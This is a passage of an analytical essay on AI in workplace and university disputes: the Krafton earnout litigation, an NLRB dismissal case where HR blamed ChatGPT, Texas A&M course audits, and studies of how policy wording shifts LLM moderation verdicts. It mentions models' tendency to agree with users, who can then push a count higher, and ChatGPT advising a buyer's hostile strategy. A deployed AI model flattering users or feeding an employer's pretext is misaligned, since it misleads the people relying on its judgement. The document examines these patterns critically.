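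Will found that Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's websites saying that it had asked the founders to lead the sequel and, falsely, that they were considering the invitation. It took control of the Steam account. Its legal department wrote to the founders demanding that they return to their old jobs, and staff collected material about Cleveland's film projects. On 27 June, with talks over the payment stalled, Krafton's head of strategy, Richard Yoon, wrote to Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton sent all three men dismissal letters on 1 July.

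ChatGPT thus supplied a good deal of the strategy, but there is much less evidence that it supplied grounds for dismissal. None of the advice that Will quotes includes a ground for dismissing anyone, and she does not find that ChatGPT drafted the letters or suggested the reason they gave. That reason, a premature release that would damage the game's reputation, resembles ChatGPT's advice to talk about quality and trust. But Krafton's executives had called the game unready on 27 May, before the first ChatGPT conversation in her account. The advice to prepare for a legal defence also seems to have prompted the search for material on Cleveland's films, which became part of a later ground. Kim could have thought of that without ChatGPT, since Park had already told him that Cleveland had become "negligent".

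Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout, so the record is incomplete. He may have asked ChatGPT for grounds in one of the deleted conversations. The deletions make that easier to suspect, but they don't establish what ChatGPT wrote.

Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, three lawyers at Mayer Brown, write in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the court expressly relied on the chatbot exchanges to establish pretext. They are right, but their title overstates the importance of those exchanges. When Will explains why she thinks the later grounds were pretexts, she puts the "No-Deal" strategy in a footnote. She relies at least as heavily on the earnout forecasts, Park's warning and Kim's messages to his staff, which would have been damaging even if Kim had never used ChatGPT.

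### The grounds changed once the lawsuit began

In its letters, Krafton gave one ground for the dismissals, the three men's "intention to proceed with a premature release of Subnautica 2". Fortis Advisors, which represents the studio's former shareholders, sued on 10 July. Krafton repeated this ground in its formal answer on 4 August, but at a hearing in September its lawyer said that the game's readiness had nothing to do with the dismissals. Krafton now claimed instead that Cleveland and McGuire had secretly gone into near-retirement while Gill covered for them, and that all three had downloaded large amounts of company data.

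The facts behind Krafton's reasons were real. Cleveland had burned out after an earlier game failed, and was working about four hours a week, mostly on a *Subnautica* film. McGuire had moved to projects on the social effects of games, including how they might help children with autism. Both had cut their salaries from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. When McGuire wanted to resign, Gill persuaded him to stay, reminding him that leaving would affect the earnout. McGuire had downloaded 99,902 files and Cleveland 72,140. Gill had exported data too, and when the studio's operations manager asked him about it, he said he was "just backing a few things up".

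Will accepted most of this but still ruled against Krafton. The founders could hardly have deceived Krafton about their roles, because it knew what those roles were. Gill had told Park in February 2024 that Cleveland would not work directly on the sequel, Krafton's finance staff had processed the pay cuts, and Park had written to Kim that Cleveland's film work might benefit the company. Krafton's best evidence was a message in which Gill assured Park that "nothing is changing". In context, he was explaining that new job titles would match what the founders already did, and Park's reply indicates that she understood him.

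The downloads were a closer question. Will called them wrong and rejected Fortis's argument that the three had an "absolute right" to the data. But she believed they were protecting the studio's work from a parent company that had taken over its website and Steam account, and noted that they kept the files confidential and returned them. This explanation fits McGuire, who downloaded his files on 27 June, better than Gill. Gill's export set off a security alert on 2 June, ten days before Krafton posted its message on the website, so the takeover cannot have been his reason, though he may have expected trouble after the hostile review in May.

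Will also held that the new grounds came too late. Under a rule that lawyers call "mend the hold", an employer that knew of a ground before a dismissal and did not use it cannot raise it later in court. This ruled out the founders' reduced roles. An employer that learns of misconduct after the dismissal may rely on it, but only if it proves that it would have dismissed the person for that alone. Will applied the second rule to the downloads. Yoon had first testified that Krafton knew of them by 27 June, then corrected this to July, and she believed the correction, which helped Krafton. But she did not believe that Krafton would have dismissed the leaders of a $500 million acquisition over a data backup and an evasive answer. She wrote that Krafton, faced with a huge bill, "went searching for a pretext".

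This is selective justification with dates attached, and few employers leave such a clear trail.

### Why a short list of grounds could be checked

The contract defined "Cause" as any of four things:

- an intentional act of fraud or dishonesty in the person's work;
- a conviction for a felony, or a plea of guilty or no contest to one;
- wilful gross misconduct that harmed the studio;
- intentional and wrongful disclosure of trade secrets or confidential information.

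By the trial, both sides agreed that only the first was at issue, and Krafton did not argue fraud. The deciding question was therefore whether any of the three had committed an intentional act of dishonesty.

Even those few words needed interpreting. Krafton argued that an act was intentional if the person did it deliberately, whatever the purpose. Will required a "conscious objective to deceive" Krafton. She reasoned that dishonesty already implies some deceit, so "intentional" must add something, and that the other grounds on the list are all serious. The choice of reading mattered because Gill's answer to the operations manager was deliberate and incomplete, which might have been enough on Krafton's reading.

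Once she had settled the meaning, Krafton's own files could prove its grounds wrong. Cleveland had not hidden his filmmaking if Krafton knew about it, and Park's messages recorded what Krafton knew. Grounds based on a broad conduct code can't be checked in this way. The right-hand column below applies an invented rule against "conduct that harms the company's interests", which is no vaguer than many rules in employers' codes.

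| What Krafton alleged | Was it an "intentional act of dishonesty"? | Did it harm the company's interests? |
|---|---|---|
| They planned to release the game too early | No. They did it openly, and the contract let them choose the date | Yes, to anyone who thinks the game was unfinished |
| The founders were hardly working on games | Only if they hid it from Krafton, and they did not | Arguably yes, even though Krafton knew |
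| They downloaded company data | Only if their aim was to deceive Krafton | Probably yes, since it put confidential files on personal devices |

Under the invented rule, all three grounds would have been arguable, and Krafton could have switched between them without much embarrassment. It did have a broader standard available in section 2(b) of the men's employment agreements, which among other things required them to give the studio "substantially all" of their working time. The dismissal letters cited that section without specifying which part the men had broken. Four hours a week would look bad under the working-time clause, but Will held that a breach of section 2(b) was not Cause. The only reason Krafton could not use this broad duty was that the sellers had negotiated a narrower test for dismissal.

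A precise rule does not make up for missing evidence. Suppose Krafton had given a model the definition of Cause along with its own account of two founders who quietly retired and a colleague who covered for them. The model could well have found dishonesty, because the prompt would not have included the messages in which Park discussed their new roles. Someone reading that verdict would at least know to ask for evidence of what Krafton knew and when. Fortis got this evidence by suing. The trial record contained 1,538 joint exhibits and 17 deposition transcripts, and litigation on that scale is far beyond the means of most people who lose a job.

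Narrow grounds for dismissal can also hurt employers. Krafton was stuck with two founders who had largely stopped doing the work it thought it had paid for, and Kim testified that he had expected the earnout period to tie them to their old jobs. Will answered that Krafton had not bargained for that. The contract even provided for a founder's departure by reducing the revenue counted towards the earnout by $1 million, which could lower the payment by about $3 million. Dhanawade and colleagues advise future buyers to consider whether their definitions of cause cover the conduct they are likely to face, and sellers to push for narrow definitions. If buyers take this advice, their grounds will be easier to meet and harder for the people they dismiss to disprove.

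### The remedy, and how the dispute ended

Krafton also argued that the three had forfeited control of the studio whether or not it had Cause to dismiss them. It said they had promised to run the business in its ordinary way, which meant having Cleveland design the games and McGuire build them. Will judged this by what the company did rather than by each founder's duties. The founders had not led the previous *Subnautica* game either, and the studio was still developing games with its players as before. Krafton also argued that damages would be enough because the men really wanted money. Will replied that money could not replace control over a creative project, and that Krafton had agreed in the contract that a court could order it to carry out its obligations.

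She ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill as chief executive and give him back the Steam account, and barred it from using the studio's board to block his decision on the launch. She did not reinstate Cleveland and McGuire, because they had already left the running of the studio to Gill. She also extended the main earnout period by 258 days, the time between Gill's dismissal and her ruling, to 15 September 2026. The question of damages was left for a second phase of the case.

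Krafton said that it respectfully disagreed and was "evaluating our options", in a statement carried by Wccftech's *Judge Orders KRAFTON to Reinstate Unknown Worlds CEO, Restore Steam Access*. It seems not to have appealed before the two sides settled. On 1 July 2026, Krafton announced that the former shareholders' representative had withdrawn the suit, according to *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026), from the Korean outlet iNews24. Krafton did not disclose the terms. Wilson, in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, reports that Gill agreed to step down again and that the game's developers would receive much larger bonuses. Holt (2026) also reports Gill's exit, in *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*. The second phase therefore produced no ruling on the money or on how to interpret Kim's deleted logs.

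### A dismissal after a conversation about pay

Daniela Melendez had no negotiated list of grounds for dismissal. Autofit, a seller of car body parts with more than 300 employees, hired her in September 2024 as an administrative assistant in Houston, at $22 an hour, and started her on the sales desk. This account comes from *Autofit Inc* (2026), a decision by Sharon Levinson Steckler, an administrative law judge at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers' right to act together over pay and conditions.

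On Melendez's second or third day, Gabby, the colleague training her, lowered her voice and asked what she earned. Gabby had worked there for nine years and had never been paid that much. She looked up the advertisement for Melendez's job, then went into the office of Elham Emadi, the executive in charge of human resources. Ten or fifteen minutes later she came back and told Melendez that she had asked about the job and said she deserved more pay, but did not qualify for the position.

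Autofit dismissed Melendez on 19 October, about three weeks after she started. Emadi's assistant, Esperanza Guevara, told her that someone else had filled her position. When Melendez asked what she could do better, Guevara said her performance was good and agreed to write her a reference, but Melendez never received it.

Melendez applied for unemployment benefit, and the Texas Workforce Commission, the state agency that handles such claims, asked Autofit why it had let her go. Guevara replied on 4 November, citing "serious breaches of confidentiality" and trouble with teamwork. She wrote that Autofit had told Melendez to keep sensitive information confidential, "yet she shared pay details with colleagues". US labour law protects employees who discuss their pay with one another, so Autofit had put an unlawful reason in writing. Melendez learned of this reason when an official read her the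 reply over the telephone, and she took the case to the NLRB.

### Who put "pay" in the explanation?

Guevara explained the sentence in two ways. In a sworn statement in July 2025, she said that "pay details" referred to Melendez taking other employees' sales commissions, or information about them, and did not mention ChatGPT. At the hearing in March 2026, she testified that she had asked Justin Shih, the acting sales manager, what had happened, put the information into the free version of ChatGPT to make it sound professional, and pasted the result into the form. She could not recall reading it thoroughly, and had thought Autofit's human resources contractor would fix any mistakes. She had told nobody about ChatGPT until she was preparing to testify, and had kept no record of the conversation.

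Parsons Behle, an American law firm, summarises her as saying that ChatGPT wrote the sentence without any input from Autofit, but her testimony was less clear. She also said she had typed in that Melendez was stealing sales and sharing sensitive information. If so, the accusation of a breach of confidence came from her, and ChatGPT can have added at most the detail that the information was about pay.

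Steckler did not believe even that. She asked why ChatGPT would have chosen pay rather than another sensitive matter, such as trade secrets, and added that Guevara could have read the text and taken the words out. Her second point is hard to answer, but the first is weaker than it seems, because language models often fill in plausible details, and pay is an obvious guess for an administrative assistant who will handle personnel matters.

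There are better reasons to doubt Guevara. Her story had changed, and she mentioned the chatbot only after the first explanation had run into trouble. Melendez had also discussed her pay with a colleague, who then went to the office that Guevara shared with Emadi. If ChatGPT invented that detail, it matched by coincidence something that had happened and that management had cause to resent. The explanation that Steckler quotes also doesn't mention stolen sales, which became Autofit's main defence, so on Guevara's account ChatGPT must have removed that accusation and replaced it with an unlawful reason.

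Autofit, like the government in the grants case, could not pass responsibility to the chatbot. Steckler treated the explanation as Autofit's own because its chief financial officer had told Guevara to answer and nobody had limited what she could write.

### Autofit's other reasons

Autofit argued that Guevara had no part in the decision and was repeating what others had told her. It said that it had no rule against discussing pay, and that it dismissed Melendez for twice taking credit for colleagues' sales and getting on badly with them. Melendez did re-enter the first of these sales, which had been cancelled, under her own name on 4 October, after a colleague told her that it belonged to someone else. Shih mentioned it in a report to Emadi on 9 October, long before any legal dispute. In the same report he wrote that Melendez had been "doing well" and needed more time, but that he would be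 cautious about trusting her with sensitive information.

Steckler nevertheless found the reasons pretextual. Managers normally settled disputes over sales, and she saw no evidence that Autofit had dismissed anybody else over one. Shih had not spoken to Gabby, who was training Melendez and might have known who told her to re-enter the sale. He had also not mentioned a second stolen sale in his sworn statement of July 2025, and Steckler concluded that Autofit discovered it only later. Emadi, who made the decision, sat through the hearing but did not testify about her reasons.

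The handbook would not have stopped Autofit. It allowed the company to choose any discipline or none, to treat each situation individually, and to dismiss an employee "at any time for any reason". It also listed stealing a co-worker's property and disclosing confidential information as unacceptable conduct. A disputed commission can look like theft, and a conversation about pay can look like a disclosure of confidential information unless the reader knows that the law protects it. Krafton lost because its reasons failed a test in its contract, but Autofit's handbook contained no real test, so the limit had to come from a statute. If Emadi had resented Melendez for something that no law protects, such as her taste in music, the stolen sale would probably have been reason enough.

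Steckler recommended that Autofit offer Melendez her job back, pay her lost earnings with interest, remove the dismissal from its files and post a notice to employees for 60 days. The NLRB's public list, *Administrative Law Judge Decisions*, still showed the case as awaiting a decision by the Board in October 2026. The Board can reject a judge's findings, and the judge's decision is not a binding precedent for other cases unless the Board adopts it.

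### Testing the chatbot's part

Guevara's account, unlike most excuses, can be partly tested. A tester could give ChatGPT the summary she described, in which a new administrative assistant stole sales, shared sensitive information and did not fit in. The tester would ask for a professional version 100 times and count how many versions mention pay. If none do, the true rate is probably below 3%, and her explanation becomes very hard to believe. If 40 do, her explanation becomes possible. Steckler mentions no such test.

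A high count would still not prove her right, since the same sentence could be expected under the other explanation. Suppose, using invented rates, that ChatGPT adds pay by itself one time in five, and that someone who knew about the conversation with Gabby would mention pay one time in two. The word "pay" in the form then favours the other explanation by 2.5 to 1, even before considering that Guevara changed her story. The first rate could be measured, but only roughly, because OpenAI has replaced its models several times since November 2024 and nobody has Guevara's exact words. A saved copy of the ChatGPT conversation would have settled the matter.

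The Krafton record could also be used to test a model's judgement. A tester could give a model the definition of Cause and Will's findings of fact, without her conclusions, and ask whether Gill committed an intentional act of dishonesty. The tester would keep the facts the same but present the question as coming from a Krafton executive who wants to avoid the earnout, from a lawyer for the founders, or from no one in particular. The tester could then repeat the test with section 2(b), or with a rule about harming the company's interests. If vague rules make it easier for users to get the answers they want, the verdicts should change with the asker more often under these rules than under the definition of Cause.

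## The Texas course reviews, where the count changed with the question

On 25 September 2025, Korry Castillo, chief strategy officer of the Texas A&M University System, a group of 12 public universities, was trying out an AI tool for reviewing courses. She asked it how many courses at one of the system's regional universities discuss feminism, and got a different number each time she rephrased the question. She apparently did not mean to test the effect of rewording. In an email to colleagues obtained by The Texas Tribune, a news outlet, she wrote that either the tool was learning from her earlier queries "or we need to fine tune our requests". Nobody is known to have asked ChatGPT the question about the humanities grants in a second wording.

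### An order to audit every course

The audit followed a dispute over a children's literature class. In July 2025 a student at the main campus in College Station filmed herself objecting to a lesson on gender identity by Melissa McCoul, a senior lecturer. Brian Harrison, a Republican state representative, posted the video on 8 September. By the end of the next day Mark Welsh, the university's president, had fired McCoul and removed her dean and department head from their posts. Welsh resigned that month.

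The system's board of regents, appointed by the state's governor, said on 9 September that Chancellor Glenn Hegar should "audit every course" for compliance with the law. The date comes from a timeline by FIRE, a free-speech group. Hegar put James Hallmark, the vice chancellor for academic affairs, in charge. Six other Texas university systems began reviews that autumn. The Texas Tribune reported that these systems said they were reviewing courses to comply with state or federal law, but noted that no such law bars universities from teaching about race, gender or sexual orientation.

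Texas A&M had no such rule of its own until 13 November, when the regents voted that no course may "advocate" race or gender ideology, or topics related to sexual orientation or gender identity, without the campus president's approval. They also barred faculty from teaching material inconsistent with the approved syllabus. In December they tightened the first rule by barring all courses from advocating these things and allowing only some graduate courses and courses outside the core curriculum (the general courses that count towards every degree) to teach them. Those courses needed the president's approval and a "necessary educational purpose", which the regents did not define.

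The regents defined both ideologies. They defined gender ideology, for example, as the idea that self-assessed gender identity should replace biological sex or is more legitimate than it. They did not define "advocate", and when the Tribune asked regent Sam Torn how advocacy differs from teaching, he said that was for the campus presidents to decide.

Officials then issued differing definitions of advocacy, according to *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and four professors filed against the regents. The system's guidance described advocacy as teaching that requires students to hold or ridicule certain beliefs. The provost at College Station also counted supporting or arguing for "a cause, policy, or group". A lecturer who argues for a view and lets students disagree is advocating only under the provost's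 definition. A model could therefore apply each definition correctly and return two different lists of courses.

### Why the count may have changed

Hallmark told the regents in November that each university would put its syllabi and course details into a database, and that AI would check them every semester for content that did not match the approved syllabus. The university system used OpenAI's services through a subscription it already had. Castillo told colleagues to expect about 20 employees to make hundreds of queries a semester.

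At least five things could have changed her numbers. One is that the rewording changed the question. More courses mention feminism than are about it, and a small rewording can change which of these is being counted, even if the tool works correctly. Another is retrieval. Many tools that answer questions about a large collection give the model only the passages that most resemble the query, so new wording can fetch different passages.

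| Possible cause | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| The wordings had different meanings | Read the listed courses and see whether the extra ones fit only the broader wording |
| Retrieval fetched different passages | Make the model check every syllabus, one at a time |
| Sampling: the model picks its words partly at random | Repeat one wording exactly, in separate conversations |
| Earlier questions in the conversation affected later answers | Ask the same questions in fresh conversations |
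| Universities were still adding syllabi to the database | Run every query on one fixed copy |

Castillo's suspicion that the tool was learning from her belongs in the fourth row. Earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's later answers, but the model does not normally retrain on a user's questions as they arrive.

The published emails show that the count varied and that officials knew it. They don't include the numbers or the wordings, or show whether Castillo ever repeated a question exactly, so nobody can use them to choose between the causes. A log of each query and the courses it returned would help a lot. The course names would matter more than the totals, because two wordings could each return 30 courses but have only 15 in common.

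Emily Bender, a computational linguist, told the Tribune that such systems only predict the next likely word. That describes every answer a language model gives, including the correct ones, so it cannot explain why this count changed. Chris Gilliard, of the Critical Internet Studies Institute, pointed to the models' tendency to agree with the user. A simple request for a number gives a model little to agree with, but a user who replied that the number looked low might well get a higher one.

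Castillo's plan to "fine tune" the requests carries a similar danger. Without a hand count of the courses that discuss feminism, she could not tell which of her numbers was most accurate. Someone in her position who expected many such courses could keep adjusting the question until the tool found many, and believe the tool was improving.

Mark Schultz, the deputy chief information officer, warned her of "an inherent risk of inaccuracy" that training could reduce but probably not remove. Hallmark nevertheless promised the regents in November that the audit would apply "consistent, evidence-based criteria". The system's spokesman, Chris Bryan, said staff were testing the prompts for accuracy and repeatability, and people would make all the decisions.

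Human review corrects only some of the errors. Staff who read the listed syllabi can clear a course that the tool listed wrongly, but they never open the syllabi it missed, so the wording of the query partly decides which courses they examine. Running hundreds of queries also makes false alarms common, as checking hundreds of rules does. If each query has a 1% chance of wrongly returning a given course, 200 independent queries have an 87% chance of doing so at least once.

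Even if the count had stayed the same from one question to the next, it would not have measured advocacy. T. Philip Nichols, who studies technology in education at Baylor University, said that asking a chatbot whether a syllabus mentions a topic "tells you nothing about how it's talked about".

### Officials changed their reasons too

It is unclear how much the tool affected the outcome. According to WTAW's *Update From The Texas A&M System And The A&M President* (2026), Hallmark said in January 2026 that AI had helped screen courses for race and gender ideology, among other things. In its account of the spring review, Texas A&M University (2026) credits faculty and department heads with most of the work. Neither account identifies a course that the tool flagged.

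The best-documented inconsistency came from people. Leonard Bright, who heads the AAUP's chapter at College Station, had taught a graduate course on ethics in public policy for seven years. According to the complaint, his department head told him on 9 January that the course needed an exemption because of some week 5 readings, which she did not name. Within days the vice provost decided that the readings were acceptable if Bright disavowed advocacy, but he might still need an exemption because his syllabus's academic freedom statement included the words "sexual orientation". The dean asked him to list every occasion when that subject would come up. Bright replied that nobody could do this for a discussion course, and the dean cancelled the course on 14 January, after the first class.

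These are one side's allegations, and Bright had told his department head that he would not seek an exemption. But if they are accurate, both officials thought the course was a problem and gave unrelated reasons, so justification consistency was poor even with no chatbot involved. Another of Bright's courses that spring received an exemption, though its syllabus also said that race, gender and sexuality would come up. The rule's vagueness would have caused trouble however well the search tool worked.

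### Rewriting the text until it passes

Texas State University, which belongs to a separate system, used AI to change the text of its catalogue. On 10 October 2025, its provost, Pranesh Aswath, announced that the Texas State University System had ordered a complete curriculum review (Courier Texas, 2025). Administrators flagged 280 courses as not neutral and told faculty to revise titles, descriptions and learning outcomes by 10 December. The rest of the catalogue was to follow by 15 May, and courses that failed the review would not appear in the 2026–27 catalogue, according to The University Star, the student newspaper.

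Administrators suggested dropping words such as "dismantling" and "decolonizing", and renaming "Combating Racism in Healthcare" as something like "Race and Public Health in America". They also supplied a prompt to paste into an AI writing assistant, asking it to "identify any language that signals advocacy", along with prescriptive conclusions and ideological commitments, and to write three versions without them. Like the manager who asked which provisions Dana had breached, they were asking the model to look for faults, and it could flag a word that "signals" advocacy even in a course that contains none.

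Some of these edits could improve a course. The administrators' guide discouraged learning outcomes that require a belief or an attitude, such as "embrace activism", and a professor who removes one can no longer grade students on it. One person the Star interviewed thought the review would be worthwhile if such outcomes were actually common.

Renaming a course is different, because the professor can teach exactly what she taught before. The rule is meant to govern teaching, but the checker reads only text, so she can satisfy it by changing the words. Students then know less about what they are signing up for, because a title like "Combating Racism in Healthcare" lets them guess the instructor's outlook and the new title conceals it. Once professors have removed the discouraged words, a search will find few of them whether or not anyone teaches differently, so a falling count would be weak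 evidence that the review had worked.

At Texas A&M, editing a syllabus can also restrict teaching, because faculty must keep to the approved version. Aaron George, a historian at Tarleton State University in the A&M system, received an email saying that his course had violated the policy. According to the complaint, nobody explained how. He guessed at the problem, deleted "LGBT Americans" from a list of groups affected by the Fourteenth Amendment, and got approval. He could learn from this which phrase to avoid, but not what the rule meant or whether he could answer a student who raised the subject.

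### Did the course descriptions matter?

Texas A&M officials said McCoul's course had not matched its description, and presented the audit as a way to ensure students knew what they were choosing. Torn said the regents were "simply making sure" that professors taught what the syllabus specified. Hallmark told them the goal was "not policing individual speech", PBS reported. Gilliard thought the project's real purpose was to shift control of education from professors to administrators and legislators.

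The feminism query supports Gilliard. A count of courses that discuss feminism cannot show whether they match their descriptions, and a course called Feminist Theory would match perfectly and still be counted. Castillo ran the query seven weeks before the regents adopted any rule on content. It may only have been a convenient trial, but it is the only search term in the emails the Tribune reviewed. Castillo said she would pass on others in person or by phone, and the system did not release its list. But from November the regents were openly restricting content, so the talk of accurate descriptions could no longer have hidden much.

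McCoul's dismissal is a better test of the stated reason, because a faculty panel examined it. The catalogue described her course as covering "representative writers, genres, texts and movements". A book about gender identity fits that description as well as almost any other book, but a critic can object that the description never mentions gender identity. Her dismissal notice said that she had ignored repeated instructions to bring the content into line. McCoul (2026), in *Original Complaint and Jury Demand*, says that she never received any such instructions. Welsh publicly gave a different reason, that the college had continued to teach inconsistent content in another course that autumn.

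The university defended the dismissal on three grounds, including "unprofessional conduct". In November 2025 the eight-member panel voted unanimously that the university had not proved good cause on any of them. The panel found no evidence that the college or the English department had directed McCoul to change her content. The AAUP says in its complaint that the faculty found the stated reason pretextual, but the panel makes no such finding in the passages McCoul quotes. Hallmark, the official leading the audit, upheld the dismissal on 19 December. He cited "good cause" in his memo without explaining it, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). McCoul sued in February 2026, asking for damages and her job back.

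### Results by late 2026

Texas A&M University reported that it reviewed about 5,400 syllabi in the spring and cancelled six courses, or 0.11%. Deans asked the president for 54 exceptions and received 48. These figures understate the review's effect, because faculty and department heads had already modified hundreds of syllabi. The university also began closing its women's and gender studies programmes, citing both the policy and low enrolment. Martin Peterson, a philosopher, had been cautiously open to using an AI tool if the university did its "homework" first. He had to drop readings from Plato's *Symposium* in an introductory course. The university answered that at least a dozen other classes would study Plato, and Peterson resigned in April.

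The AAUP says the College of Arts and Sciences cancelled three more courses for the autumn and required changes to seven. In September the regents also removed 350 entries from the system's core lists and kept 1,254, by Duke Law's count. That review came under a different state law, and universities may still offer the removed courses as electives. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the system did not explain why it had picked particular courses for removal, including those on LGBTQ literatures, climate change and the Bible as literature.

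Texas State would not say whether it had revised or removed any courses. *Texas Tech Using AI To Eliminate Courses Conservatives Disagree With* (Jurado, 2026), an opinion piece that draws on reporting by The New York Times, says that the Texas Tech system, which the AAUP is also suing, gave faculty an AI-assisted report on subjects they could no longer teach. In the A&M case, the judge had not ruled by early September. The union has asked the court to preserve its First Amendment claims, according to Law360's *Union Fights To Preserve Challenge To Texas A&M 'Woke' Ban*.

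## How the wording and layout of a policy change moderation verdicts

Korry Castillo's count of courses on feminism changed whenever she rephrased her question, and she couldn't tell whether the tool had erred or she had asked for something different. Content moderation researchers can check more easily, because they give a model the same posts under two wordings of a policy and compare its verdicts with labels people have already assigned. A policy also seems safer from this problem than a user's question, because a platform or an employer writes it once and applies it to everybody.

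### From labelled examples to written instructions

In the older pipeline, a platform's policy staff write guidelines, human annotators apply them to thousands of posts, and engineers train a classifier until its outputs match most of the annotators' labels. The classifier never processes the guidelines, so changing their wording or punctuation doesn't affect its outputs until annotators label more posts.

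Policy-as-prompt skips the labelling and the training, so an edit to the policy takes effect with the next post. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), researchers at Spotify, point out that annotators sometimes misread guidelines, but their mistakes tend to average out over thousands of labels. A prompt lacks this averaging, so if a model handles one sentence of the policy oddly, it can do so for every post that the sentence covers.

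### Spotify's experiment

The team worked with moderators from a large music platform, who labelled 2,115 playlist requests typed by users. The paper reports results for six labels: harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content, "jailbreak" (an attempt to talk the model out of its rules) and no violation. The team gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, a description of each category and had it choose one for each request.

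The researchers then rewrote the descriptions in five ways: with altered punctuation, with bullet points and sections, concisely, verbosely, and in plain language meant for human annotators. They ran each version five times and averaged the accuracy, the share of requests that the model labelled as the moderators had. The version with bullet points and sections had the highest accuracy and the verbose one the lowest. Putting the same policy into the data formats XML, YAML or JSON also changed the accuracy.

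The versions contained similar information, but the published samples differ slightly in meaning. The original rule on hate covers requests that "incite violence or hatred", while the verbose rule is broader and covers those that have "the potential to incite or provoke" them. The original list of protected groups ends with characteristics linked to systemic discrimination, but the plain-language list ends with "other similar traits". A model that followed each version faithfully would give a few different verdicts, so some of the variation may come from applying the rules correctly.

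### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Overall accuracy was 0.7890 with the repunctuated policy and 0.7897 with the concise one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.631). But the two versions led to different verdicts in some cases, and accuracy in individual categories also differed.

Suppose for simplicity that both figures cover all 2,115 requests. The first version then gets about 446 wrong and the second about 445. If they make the same mistakes, they disagree on one or two requests. If no request defeats both of them, they disagree on 891, or 42%. In general, if two versions have error rates e₁ and e₂, the share d of items on which their verdicts differ lies in the range

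|e₁ − e₂| ≤ d ≤ e₁ + e₂.

This is called predictive multiplicity, meaning that equally accurate models or prompts give conflicting answers on individual items. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studies medical predictions, distinguishes it from correctness, since a patient's prediction may be right even if an equally good model would have reversed it. The conflicts in that study were concentrated in particular cases, mostly ones that models often got wrong. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) applies the idea to prompts under the name "prompt multiplicity".

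By the same formula, two versions that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of items, while two that are each 79% accurate can disagree on up to 42%. A model makes more errors, whoever supplies the labels, when the rule is vague and the conduct is borderline, so a clause such as "unprofessional conduct" leaves much more room for conflicting verdicts than a ban on posting customers' card numbers.

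Palla and colleagues do not report how many requests changed label between the two versions, and some would have changed if they had run the same prompt again. They report firmer evidence from a test of larger models, where the structured and plain-language policies had almost the same average accuracy but differed by about five points on hate. At least one hateful request in twenty therefore received a different answer, and results in other categories offset this difference in the average. Sensitivity to style fell as models got bigger but did not disappear.

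### What happens as a policy gets longer

A second experiment by the same team suggests that longer policies can help models. They began with one-line rules and added facts and examples in stages until they had full guidelines, and average accuracy rose. These additions gave the model new information, whereas the verbose version, which scored poorly, had added words without adding rules.

Some categories gained much more than others, and the hate rule may help explain why. One early draft of the rule names slurs, the next two leave them out and name other conduct instead, such as calls for violence, and the last restores them. A request containing a slur could easily get a different verdict under the two drafts that omit slurs, even though the policy kept growing.

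Detailed rules also did better in tests of current models on Bluesky posts. Besides halving the flagging, they raised F1, a score that rewards catching violations and not flagging innocent posts, by up to 25%, according to Majumdar and colleagues. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, two open models made the same decision regardless of how much of the policy they received for 95% and 96% of posts. A model that never flagged anything would have reached 100%, and human annotators found only 27 violations in the sample. That is fewer than the 40 to 50 posts for which each model's decision depended on the amount of policy text.

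Extra text can also make judgements worse. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how models treat reclaimed slurs, words that members of a group have taken back for their own use. Adding definitions to the prompt improved some judgements and worsened others, and models often repeated the definition instead of considering who was speaking and to whom.

Bluesky's policy is about a ninth as long as Meta's, so these results may not carry over to the longest codes. Earlier studies that the Spotify team cites found that models do worse as their input grows, well before it reaches the maximum length they accept. An employer with a forty-page code would have to test whether the benefit of detail outweighs the drop in performance.

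### Exchanging two letters

Rewording or rearranging a prompt can change a verdict even when the rules stay the same. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined seven public sets of test items, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and acceptable ones, and asked models to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone. Hu then ran four small open models on three of the sets, first with the letters swapped, so that (A) meant "do not flag", and then with the original letters and a paraphrased policy.

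He measured the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable items that a model flags, and the miss rate, which is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate first and the miss rate second.

| Model and test set | Original prompt | Letters exchanged | Policy paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 6% / 50% |
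| OLMo-2-7B, WildGuard | 5% / 33% | 31% / 9% | 17% / 24% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 21% / 0% | 16% / 3% | 24% / 0% |

The first row shows the most dramatic change. Ethics consists of short descriptions of actions, and the model should flag the immoral ones. Suppose there are 100 of each kind, which is close to the real split. With the original letters, OLMo flags 3 acceptable actions and 20 immoral ones, for a total of 23. With the letters exchanged, it flags 73 and 98, for a total of 171. At least 148 of the 200 verdicts have changed, yet errors only fall from 83 to 75, which raises accuracy from 58.5% to 62.5%. An operator who tracked only accuracy would see a slight improvement and miss that most of the actions flagged under the second prompt had been cleared under the first.

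One possible cause is the order of the options. OLMo answered (B) about 177 times when (B) meant "leave it alone" and about 171 times when it meant "flag", so it seems to have favoured the second option largely regardless of the action attached to it. Gemma favoured (A) in the same test, though less strongly.

Swapping the letters reversed the main type of error in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, all with OLMo or Gemma. The paraphrase reversed it in only one. These counts leave out changes that are large but don't reverse the main type of error. Under the paraphrase, Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%, but Hu counts the main type of error as unchanged because the model still flagged too much.

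### Do stronger models do better?

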